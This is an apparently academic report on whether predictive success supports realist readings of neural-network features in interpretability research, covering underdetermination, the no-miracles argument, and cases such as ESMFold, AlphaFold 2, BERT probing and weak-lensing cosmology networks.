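# Predictive success and the underdetermination of interpretations in interpretability research

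## Two inferences from predictive success

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network stand for and how the network gets from an input to an output. Much of their evidence is predictive success, meaning accurate output on cases that weren't used in fitting. The predictions can be a network's own, such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather, or they can come from a researcher's explanation of a network, such as a forecast of how it will respond to a new sentence. In both cases, many incompatible accounts can predict equally well, so accurate predictions don't by themselves show that the features involved are real.

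Predictive success is used to support two different inferences. The first is that a feature a network uses corresponds to something in the domain it predicts (a domain claim). The second is that an interpreter's account describes what the network itself represents or computes (a network claim).

Protein folding gives an example of a domain claim. ESMFold is a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether networks of this kind have "truly learned the physical principles of how proteins fold". Anyone who answers yes because the predicted shapes are accurate is making a claim about proteins as well as about software. For an example of a network claim, suppose a researcher builds a dictionary of features for a language model and can reconstruct the model's internal state on almost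 any sentence from a handful of entries. If the researcher concludes that the model works with those features, that is a claim about the model, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the sentences in the training text are true.

An interpretation can be right about a model without being right about the world, and the reverse is also possible. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) write in *From Observation to Insight*, "Interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world". They point to networks trained on single-cell data, where researchers found circuits that track which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. An account of such a circuit could describe the network correctly and still be a poor guide to the cell. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a reverse case in the language model BERT. Parts of speech are real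 enough in language, and a simple readout of BERT's internal states recovers them with over 97% accuracy. Yet when experimenters removed the information that such readouts use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

A single study often raises both questions. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes feature dictionaries for ESMFold and links their entries into a circuit. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the circuit's connections, but that figure bears mainly on the domain claim. A supported connection could still misdescribe how ESMFold computes its output, and some of the other 27% could be accurate about ESMFold even if they correspond to nothing in a protein.

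With older scientific models, people can learn about the domain by reading the model's parts. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model "elementwise representational" when every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon. In their example, a researcher predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from their language grades with a straight line. The slope, 0.77, is the strength of the association between the two grades. She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available student attributes, and the average squared error on unseen students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The network predicts much better, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about students, because what a weight does depends on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the network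 as a whole represents the phenomenon but its individual elements do not.

Accuracy alone therefore does not establish the connection between model and world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this gap "link uncertainty". *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) summarises her view that evidence from outside the model closes the gap by tying the model to the phenomenon. According to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Sullivan holds that without that evidence a machine-learning model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how things might work.

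### The parts of a network and the tools for reading them

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list. If a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last list is the output. These lists are the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights inside each f stay fixed after training.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the word "feature". It can refer to a vehicle, which is something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. It can also refer to content, which is the property of the input that the vehicle encodes, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Single neurons rarely correspond one-to-one with contents. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a well-known example, a unit in an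 image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Many researchers therefore now look for directions that span many neurons.

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations. Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate the distance between two amino acids from ESMFold's internal state for that pair. The probe predicted distance poorly at the start of the network's 48-block core, but in the late blocks it accounted for about 90% of the variance in distance on proteins that weren't used to fit it. This establishes that the activations contain information about distance, but it doesn't establish that later layers use it.

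A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. One half of it, the encoder φ, turns an activation a into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder ψ, tries to rebuild a from that list. Training minimises the average of

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁,

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. The names come afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the inputs that switch an entry on and writes a description.

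A circuit is a part of a network that an interpreter claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram showing which components or features feed into which others.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the output changes. In patching, the experimenter copies in activations from a run on a different input. Lu and colleagues copied internal states from proteins containing a hairpin (two strands folded back against each other) into the run for a protein with a helix at the same place, and also did the reverse. When they patched every block of the core, about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts produced the donor's shape in the target protein. In steering, the experimenter instead adds a chosen direction to the activations and can vary its strength.

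### Underdetermination, realism and constructive empiricism

Evidence underdetermines an account when it fits two or more incompatible accounts equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on.

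Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian, gave the classic account of the problem in science at the start of the twentieth century. He argued that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so when the prediction fails, the failure does not show which of them is false. In the 1950s, W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. Philosophers now call this holist underdetermination, and interpretability researchers face it constantly. If steering along an "honesty" direction fails to make a language model more honest, the label may be wrong, or the steering may have been too strong or applied at the wrong layer. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that an apparent success may reflect how the experimenter injected the change rather than the variable itself.

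Duhem also saw a different problem, now called contrastive underdetermination, in which no prediction has failed but the same evidence supports more than one theory. The standard illustration is drawing a curve through data points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. Most of this report is about contrastive underdetermination, and it matters a great deal whether it is temporary or permanent. Rival theories may be equally supported only because the deciding evidence has not come in yet, or they may be equally supported by all possible evidence. Newton's mechanics is the textbook example of permanent equivalence, because it yields the same observable predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed.

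Philosophers disagree about how serious underdetermination is. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that any judgment of empirical equivalence is provisional, because new instruments change what people can observe. Philip Kitcher asked sceptics to produce an actual rival before expecting anyone to give up a good theory. Kyle Stanford answers that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well. In interpretability, Kitcher's demand is unusually easy to meet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. It also points out that a network may contain several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Two interpreters who name different pathways can then both have found a real one, though either would be wrong to call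 theirs the only mechanism.

Scientific realism is the best-known position that underdetermination threatens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, realists hold that the world exists independently of minds, that scientific statements are literally true or false, and that the best theories give knowledge of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. Their favourite argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Realism about features is the similar view that the features in a successful account exist in the network or the domain, independently of the method that found them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes much of the field as realist in this sense, searching for the one true algorithm.

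The main alternative is constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). It holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* distinguishes this view from older forms of instrumentalism, which did not take statements about unobservable things literally. A constructive empiricist takes talk of electrons literally but can accept the theory without believing that part of it. As Joshi and colleagues put it, a researcher who takes this attitude to an SAE can use its features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real internal concepts.

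The encyclopedia advises against using underdetermination as the argument for constructive empiricism. A theory is empirically adequate if it fits everything observable, past and future, and the evidence collected so far does not favour that claim over the claim that the theory fits everything observed up to now. If a tie in the evidence forbade belief, it would forbid belief in empirical adequacy too. Constructive empiricism also does not add a competing theory. As Stanford (2023) points out in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, believing only a theory's observable consequences is not another account of the hidden workings.

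The analogy with physics is also imperfect. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what the unaided senses can detect, which excludes even a cell seen under a microscope. Nothing inside an artificial network is hidden in the way an electron is, because a researcher with access can print every activation and rerun the same input many times. But the activations alone don't determine which description of them is correct.

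### Three small cases

Very small examples bring out how different the sources of ambiguity can be.

Suppose a system has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, which are always equal in the data. The output y is 0 when both are 0, and 1 when both are 1. Both y = x₁ and y = x₂ fit the data perfectly. Exactly four rules do, and they differ only on inputs that don't appear in the data.

| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
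|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input (1,0) separates x₁ from x₂, and adding (0,1) resolves the remaining ambiguity. More data in which x₁ and x₂ are equal would not help. Joshi and colleagues describe a realistic version of this problem, in which a method will not recover sentiment and topic separately if they always shift together in the texts. An interpreter can test what a network computes by giving it the input (1,0), but the output is evidence only about the network's rule. To learn which rule holds in the domain, someone has to find or create a real case in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

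Suppose two networks each have one internal number, h. The first sets h = x and outputs 2h. The second sets h = 2x and outputs h. Both output 2x for every x, so no set of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Inspecting h can, because when x = 3, h is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second. Intervening on h can too, because setting it to 5 makes the first network output 10 and the second output 5. This illustrates Laudan and Leplin's point, since the networks are equivalent only when the evidence is limited to inputs and outputs.

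The difference may not be worth knowing. Stanford replies to the Newtonian example that a sensible theory should drop the claim about absolute velocity. Similarly, an interpreter might say only that h carries x up to a change of scale. That is harder to do when the coordinates mix. Joshi and colleagues consider an autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q. For any reversible transformation t, a new pair that undoes t after encoding and applies it before decoding rebuilds every input exactly as well as the old one. Little is lost if t only rescales the coordinates. But if t rotates them, one solution may have separate coordinates for speech and music, while an equally good solution blends the two in both coordinates. Inspection no longer helps, because the activations are the same whichever solution the interpreter prefers. The sparsity penalty in an SAE excludes many of these alternatives,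 though Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still score about the same. Only further assumptions or more varied data can make the answer identifiable, that is, fix it up to harmless changes such as rescaling.

In the last case there is one network, and everyone agrees on all its numbers. A single internal variable is high on some texts and low on others. One interpreter labels it "cold" and another labels it "discomfort", and both labels correctly predict its value on every text examined so far (blizzards, unheated flats, mild spring days). Inspecting the numbers cannot settle the dispute, which is only about what the variable should be called. Testing the labels requires texts for which they predict different values, such as descriptions of a stifling train carriage or a pleasant swim in an icy lake. If the variable is high for the carriage and low for the lake, "cold"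 is wrong. If it is high for both, each label is too narrow, and there may not yet be a word for the right description. Held-out text from the same source may not be enough, because cold and discomfort may occur together there too.

Lu and colleagues faced this problem with electric charge. To find a "charge" direction in the folding networks, they averaged the internal states for three positively charged amino acids (lysine, arginine and histidine) and subtracted the average for two negatively charged ones (aspartate and glutamate). But the positive three are also bulkier than the negative two, so "size" would fit those amino acids as well as "charge". They tested the label with steering experiments. When they pushed facing strands towards the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart in the predicted structure, and when they pushed neighbouring helices towards opposite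 charges, the helices moved closer together. Matched random directions had weaker effects. We would expect likes to repel and opposites to attract if the direction represents charge, but not if it represents size. The results are therefore good evidence that the label describes what the networks compute. They are weaker evidence for the domain claim because, as Lu and colleagues say, their checks do not establish that a real protein with the target sequence would take up the altered fold.

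## The realist case: success as evidence of accurate representation

Lu and colleagues did not draw conclusions about real proteins from what they found inside folding networks, but a realist would. These networks predict the shapes of proteins outside their training data, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they represented proteins wrongly. This is the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous in 1975 as a defense of realism about scientific theories. He wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...".

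In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (*Synthese*, 2024), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extend the argument to machine learning. They argue that anyone who accepts it for theories should also accept it for successful AI systems, but they don't claim that it is sound.

### Why one successful theory is not enough

Let T mean that a theory is approximately true, and S that it has made many correct predictions of new phenomena. The premises of the simplest version of the argument are that a true theory would probably succeed, so P(S|T) is high, and that a false one probably wouldn't, so P(S|not T) is low. The conclusion is that a successful theory is probably true, so P(T|S) is high.

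The conclusion doesn't follow, for the same reason that a positive result on a good medical test doesn't mean the patient is probably ill. Suppose a test detects 95% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, and one person in a thousand has the disease. Among 100,000 people, the test finds 95 of the 100 who are ill, but it also flags 4,995 healthy people. Fewer than 2% of those who test positive have the disease. Ignoring how rare the disease is in the first place is the base-rate fallacy, and Colin Howson and other philosophers have accused the no-miracles argument of committing it. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows where the gap is:

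P(T|S) / P(not T|S) = [P(S|T) / P(S|not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)].

The two premises make the first ratio on the right large, but they don't determine P(T), the probability of T before any success. If P(S|T) is 0.9 and P(S|not T) is 0.1, a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.9, but a prior of 0.01 gives only about 0.08. A realist can't simply assume a high prior, because the anti-realist disputes it. In *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, Dieks describes an empiricist who expects countless hypotheses to fit the same data, including many that nobody will ever formulate, and who therefore gives each of them a tiny chance of being true. This empiricist treats underdetermination as a reason to start with a very low P(T).

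Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, reply that Howson's objection applies to only one version of the argument. Their preferred version, as Rowbottom and colleagues present it, draws on the record of a whole field. Let R be the finding that a fraction r of the theories examined so far in the field have succeeded. Both sides can accept R, because people can count successes without agreeing on which theories are true. If the theory in question resembles a random pick from the field, the probability that it succeeds, P(S|R), equals r.

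Now write H for the probability that a true theory succeeds, given R, and L for the probability that a false one does. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so

P(S|R) = H × P(T|R) + L × [1 − P(T|R)].

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in P(T|R) gives

P(T|R) = (P(S|R) − L) / (H − L).

The simple version left the prior open, but we can calculate it from the success rate, H and L. Rowbottom and colleagues give an example where H = 0.9, L = 0.1 and the success rate is 0.3. The prior is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. The posterior is the share of successes that come from true theories, which is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. So a successful theory can be more likely true than false even in a field where most theories fail.

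The result depends heavily on L, however. If false theories succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the prior falls to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, and the posterior to about 0.43. A successful theory is then more likely to be false than true, although the success rate in the field hasn't changed.

| L (how often false theories succeed) | Prior P(T\|R) | Posterior P(T\|S,R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
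| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

(H = 0.9 and P(S|R) = 0.3 throughout.)

The posterior drops below one half once L passes 0.18. So the frequency version supplies a base rate only to someone who already knows L, and L is hard to measure because finding out how often false theories succeed requires knowing which theories are false. Dieks also gives some reason to doubt that L is low: classical physics works extremely well for everyday objects, even though physicists now regard it as a limiting case of theories with a very different picture of what exists.

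Dieks also objects, more radically, that an empiricist can hold that the scientific method produces theories that predict well whether or not they are true. In that case H equals L, the formula for the prior has zero in its denominator, and success raises confidence that the theory works without changing the probability that it is true. Realists reply that the method tends to lead to truth, but Dieks observes that nothing in the usual description of the method (propose general hypotheses, respect the data, prefer simplicity) guarantees this.

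Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defends the argument differently, objecting that the disease calculation assumes the patient is a random member of the population, whereas scientists don't pick theories at random. This objection to the analogy is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the frequency version of the argument, which gets P(S|R) from r by treating the theory as a random pick.

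### Replacing the theory with a network

Rowbottom and colleagues apply the same probabilistic reasoning to AI systems. They ask whether an AI system accurately represents the things its task is about, rather than whether a theory is approximately true. They also replace the success rate among theories in a field with the success rate among predictive AI systems in science.

The second substitution can mislead because the success rate will be low if failed training runs count and high if only published systems do. The rate may also differ between fields. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, finds that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are, so a rate for AI across all of science may be a poor guide to the rate in protein folding.

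The first substitution answers the worry that a network contains no sentences, so nothing in it could be true. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that truth is a special case of faithful representation. A map can be accurate without being true or false, and it can carry the information that the Nile is 4,100 miles long. Accuracy also comes in degrees. A pendulum model with friction and a periodic push represents a grandfather clock more accurately than a model of a simple swinging weight does. Besides, many philosophers already think of scientific theories as collections of models rather than sentences, so the original argument needs the same adjustment.

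A second worry is that representation may require someone to intend it. The philosopher Ronald Giere gave two reasons. Any two things are similar in some respect, so somebody has to specify which similarities matter. Similarity also runs in both directions, but a city doesn't represent its map. On this basis Florian Boge argues that talk of representations inside a network is at best metaphorical unless a human interprets them. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that Giere's reasons show only that a representation must be *about* its target. Leading theories in the philosophy of mind use causes, structural resemblance or function to explain how brain states can be about things without anyone intending it. A realist who accepts those theories should allow the same for networks. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, has improved at its task by trial and error, for instance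 by learning to disregard some of the known protein structures supplied to it as templates. Rowbottom and colleagues think its behaviour would be mysterious if nothing inside it were about protein shapes.

That last step is itself a small no-miracles argument, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the larger one. A sequel, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), argues only for "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. This weaker conclusion is easier to defend, but it is compatible with anti-realism and so gives less support to realism about features.

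The remaining worry is that nobody can identify a theory inside a network. Rowbottom and colleagues respond with the example of Neptune's discovery. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet. Besides Newton's law of gravitation, he needed estimates of masses, a model that treats planets as points, several mathematical approximations and the assumption that there was just one unseen planet. To guess the size of its orbit, he used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. The prediction's success therefore supports the accuracy of all these elements taken together, and a network can be accurate in the same overall way.

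This reply creates a problem for realism about features. If an accurate whole can include the Titius–Bode law, an accurate network can include features that correspond to nothing in its domain. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't establish a domain claim about any particular feature, which is usually the kind of claim interpretability researchers want to make.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is also Rowbottom and colleagues' main case study. At CASP14, a competition that tests predicted protein structures against experimentally determined ones, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

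The system works in two stages. The first, called the Evoformer, starts from the amino acid sequence and an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences. It produces two matrices, one describing how the protein compares with its relatives and the other how pairs of amino acids are likely to sit in space. The second stage turns these into a three-dimensional structure and refines it repeatedly. The designers built in some domain knowledge. The system compares sequences because related proteins tend to fold alike. Its distance estimates also have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a route through a third.

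Rowbottom and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that H is high because a system that had learned how sequence relates to structure would very probably succeed. They argue that L is low because a system that misrepresented proteins, perhaps by violating geometrical constraints, would be much less likely to succeed.

That second comparison is too easy, because impossible geometry shows up in predictions, while L also covers systems whose errors don't. A network that exploits correlations among related sequences might predict final shapes very well even if nothing in it corresponds to the forces that fold a chain. Whether it "accurately represents its target" depends on whether the target is the final shape or the folding process, and AlphaFold 2's competition results are much better evidence about the shape than about the process. Rowbottom and colleagues themselves say that the argument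 doesn't reveal how AlphaFold 2 represents its domain.

Another reply is that a network's success needs no special explanation, because training adjusts the network until it predicts well. Van Fraassen said something similar about science, where only the successful theories survive. Rowbottom and colleagues borrow an answer from Jarrett Leplin. Tough qualifying rounds explain why the finalists at Wimbledon are great players, but not what makes these particular people so good at tennis. Likewise, training explains how DeepMind obtained an accurate system, but not why the finished system is accurate. It would perform just as well if it had "popped into existence fully formed on DeepMind's servers". This seems right, but it doesn't answer Dieks, because the property that explains the finished network's success might be reliance on a good proxy rather than accurate representation.

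Rowbottom and colleagues admit that their parallel may not help realists, because an anti-realist could use it as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the no-miracles argument. Suppose it is absurd to think that predictively successful networks generally represent their domains accurately. If the argument for theories has the same form, it must be a bad argument too.

A realist could avoid this by showing that networks differ from theories in a relevant way, and the obvious candidate is L. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, notes that a large enough network can approximate practically any smooth function, which is why engineers worry about memorisation and fitting spurious correlations. If inaccurate networks succeed more often than false theories do, the argument could work for theories and fail for networks. Researchers can also investigate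 L for networks in a way they can't for theories, by writing the rules of an artificial domain, training networks on it, and checking whether the ones that predict well have represented the rules.

### Sullivan and Kieval on what it takes to represent

All of this assumes that a network can represent its domain. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) holds that deep learning models represent their targets, but as highly idealised models. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* develops a similar view by comparing networks to the toy models of social science and physics.

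Thomas Schelling's account of racial segregation is a standard toy model. Pieces on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours are of the same kind, and the board ends up segregated. The board isn't much like a city, because moving is free, there is no institutional racism, and nothing else affects whether a piece moves. Sullivan adopts James Nguyen's view that the model still represents cities, because a reader with the right key can translate facts about it into true claims. Here the claim is that cities are susceptible to segregation even when residents have only a weak preference about their neighbours' race. The model doesn't have to resemble a city to support this claim, just as a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one but supports the same conclusions once the viewer knows about the inversion.

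Sullivan thinks the translation takes two steps for a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. An interpretability method first has to turn the network's weights into features that people can understand, such as differences in pigmentation. A second key connects those features to melanoma, which gives the claim that moles with such differences may be cancerous. She grants that nobody may know the right key for a given network. Her fallback is that networks can still help people understand what is possible, even if they represent nothing, as long as their idealisations don't fail. She leaves open what would count as such a failure.

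Kieval objects that scientists who use networks rarely do any of this translating. People who use Schelling's model treat squares as places to live and pieces as residents, but people who apply an off-the-shelf network to their data assign no meaning to its parts and just read off the prediction. He relies on Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account of what a scientific community needs before it can justifiably reason from a model to the world. One requirement is "characterization", which means interpreting the model's elements in light of what is known about the target, and generic networks lack it. We must then either deny that these networks represent anything or loosen the idea of representation until any inference from one thing to another is enough, and neither option is attractive.

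Probes and patching can support a claim about the network, namely that it uses information about some property. Kieval thinks this doesn't supply the missing interpretation, because such a claim doesn't automatically establish a claim about the domain or give people a representation of the world that they can reason with.

Kieval's own solution is to look at how a network was designed. When engineers build theoretical knowledge into a network, as DeepMind did with the triangle inequality in AlphaFold 2, they gain some reason to think its internal representations follow real structure, even if nobody can read them. A generic network gives weaker grounds for thinking so. On this view, AlphaFold 2 can represent proteins, while a standard network with the same accuracy might not.

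A constraint makes predictive success stronger evidence of accurate representation if it rules out networks that would have predicted well for the wrong reasons. If it rules out only networks that would have predicted badly, the successful networks are the same as before, and their success is no better as evidence. The triangle inequality probably rules out more networks that would have predicted badly than networks that would have predicted well for the wrong reasons.

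Neither Sullivan nor Kieval thinks that accurate output is enough for people to learn about the world from a network's parts, which narrows their disagreement. Sullivan has the stronger position where a translation exists. Lu and colleagues' charge direction is a plausible example, though they needed prior knowledge of electric charge to find it. Kieval's description fits the much more common case in which nobody has tried to find a translation.

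### Success inside the network

The no-miracles argument can also support claims about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, according to which neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. By contrast, people can trust an oracle's predictions only on its track record. For each network and range of inputs, they posit an idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this the "ur-explanation", and finding it is the goal of interpretability.

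An interpreter's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. This standard is stricter than predicting the outputs correctly. Two programs can sort a list by different steps and return the same result, so a description of one would predict the other's output perfectly but misdescribe how the other produces it.

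Ayonrinde and Jaburi then use the no-miracles argument twice. They first argue, much as Rowbottom and colleagues do, that networks predict so well that their representations must correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. The second use concerns an interpreter's account that predicts the activations at every layer. The activations must also pass three tests adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. They must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by patching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would be a miracle if accounts meeting these conditions routinely failed to match the ur-explanation. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

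The tests help rule out some interpretations. The part-of-speech interpretation of BERT, for example, would probably fail the second test, since the model predicted words almost as well after experimenters removed that information. But passing the tests doesn't show that an interpretation is uniquely correct. An interpretation's success is evidence against its rivals only if the rivals would have failed, and the autoencoders with rotated coordinates all succeed equally well.

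Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an extreme case, a complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input, which matches every activation perfectly but refers to no features. They set it aside because it is neither concise nor illuminating. That is a good reason to want a different explanation, but it means that fit to the activations doesn't pick out the features. They could reply that networks generalise by learning compressible structure, so a compact account is more likely to be right. This may be true, but it is an extra assumption about simplicity, and it doesn't decide between two equally compact accounts.

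The base-rate problem also applies here. To know how much an account's success supports its faithfulness, a researcher needs to know how often unfaithful accounts would do just as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest statistical tests of proposed circuits, but they concede that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak to justify the conclusion.

They are also less realist about good explanations than about features. They say the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and on how much precision the interpreter needs. Someone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions in activation space. Realism about features is consistent with this view, because there could be one ur-explanation and many useful ways to present it. But an interpreter has only the presentations, and has to work out from them which features belong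 to the network.

Even a unique ur-explanation might be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, it holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form holds only that humans can understand most of the important behaviour. The principle assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. It also requires that humans could learn the network's concepts, even if they don't start with them.

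Alien concepts are an obvious threat to the principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that nobody could translate into human terms. They don't argue that such concepts are rare. They argue that interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak principle is true, which gives researchers a reason to hope that it is true but isn't evidence for it. They also haven't defined the complexity class. Until someone defines it, a defender could assign any incomprehensible network to a higher class, and no discovery would count against the principle.

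Realism about features doesn't depend on the principle. A network could use a feature that exists independently of every interpretability method and that no human could understand. A researcher might still find the corresponding direction, measure it and use it to predict the network's output, without being able to say what it represents.

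## The instrumentalist case: features as useful tools

Someone who finds a direction that predicts a network's output can use it without deciding what it represents or whether the network really has such a feature. Instrumentalists recommend leaving both questions open. The best support for this attitude comes from cases where competent researchers studied successful networks and found different features.

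### Yao and Hagar's three kinds of feature

Scientists sometimes train a network on a system they don't fully understand, then study the network in the hope that it has learned something they missed. The philosophers of science Yao and Hagar (2024) call this the feature-oriented approach. They argue that scientists who use it mean three different things by "feature". A parametric feature is part of the network, such as a filter learned in training. A diagnostic feature is a pattern in the input that the network's output responds to. A real-world feature, the kind the scientists want to find, is a property of the system under study.

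Suppose a network that recognises animals responds to an ear-shaped pattern. The pattern may include some background pixels beside the ear, so a correct description of what the network responds to can be slightly wrong about animals. Turning a claim about a parametric or diagnostic feature into a claim about the domain, here animals, therefore requires a further step of interpretation.

That step is less safe if, as Yao and Hagar argue, each task has many possible sets of features and many ways to read them, even when the networks learn it from similar data. Equally accurate networks can learn different filters, two methods of analysis can pick out different patterns in the same input, and people can read the same pattern as a sign of different things in the world. Accuracy doesn't help to choose among these candidates, because they all come from accurate networks.

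Background knowledge often helps. People know what cats look like, so they can reject the claim that a cat detector works by recognising carpets. But a scientist looking for something new has no such check. She won't discover much if she keeps only the features that fit what she already believes, yet she has little reason to prefer one surprising feature to another.

### Peaks and voids

Yao and Hagar's cosmology case shows how this happens. Matter bends light from distant galaxies and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. By measuring the distortion in many galaxies, astronomers can map the matter in between, including dark matter. These maps have peaks where matter is concentrated and voids where it is sparse. Cosmologists use the maps to estimate Ωₘ, the average density of matter, and σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps. Nobody knows the exact values for the real universe, so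 researchers train networks on simulated maps, for which they chose the values.

Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018), in *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, built a network whose error was roughly half that of a standard method, which counts peaks by their height. To find out why, they looked at the network's first-layer filters. One was close to a discrete Laplace operator, which compares a pixel with its neighbours by subtraction. Another resembled a Roberts cross, which measures how quickly values change along a diagonal. Near a peak, both filters measure steepness. They concluded that the network did well partly because it used the steepness of peaks. They then dropped the network and counted peaks by steepness, which worked even better.

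| Method (noiseless simulated maps) | Error in Ωₘ (× 1,000) | Error in σ₈ (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting peaks by height | 11.2 | 22.8 |
| Neural network | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Counting peaks by steepness (Roberts cross) | 4.3 | 9.7 |

Two years later, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, studied another accurate network for the same task. They applied seven saliency methods, which score each pixel by its importance to the output, and got very different pictures. Three methods highlighted the peaks. The two simplest, which rely on how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, highlighted low-density regions around the troughs.

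To choose between the methods, Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers and ran each method again. A method that produces much the same picture with random weights can't be showing what the original network learned. The correlation between the two pictures was 0.88 for one of the methods that highlighted peaks and practically zero for the two simplest methods. Those two assigned 86% and 83% of the total importance on noiseless maps to regions of below-average density.

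So the filters suggested peaks and the saliency scores suggested voids. Background knowledge didn't settle the question because it supported both answers. Ribli and colleagues could cite earlier work in which the two cosmological numbers affected the profiles of peaks, and Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues a study that found most of the cosmological information in large voids.

The conflict is milder than it first appears, though. Yao and Hagar grant in a note that peaks and voids may both carry information and could be used together. The two teams also studied different networks. Ribli and colleagues took their filters from a network with larger filters and coarser maps, which they trained because it was easier to inspect than the one with the low error. And a Laplace filter responds to both peaks and troughs, with opposite signs, so finding one doesn't establish that a network relies on peaks.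 The success of the steepness count is good evidence that steepness carries information about the simulated universes, but steepness would carry that information even if no network had ever used it.

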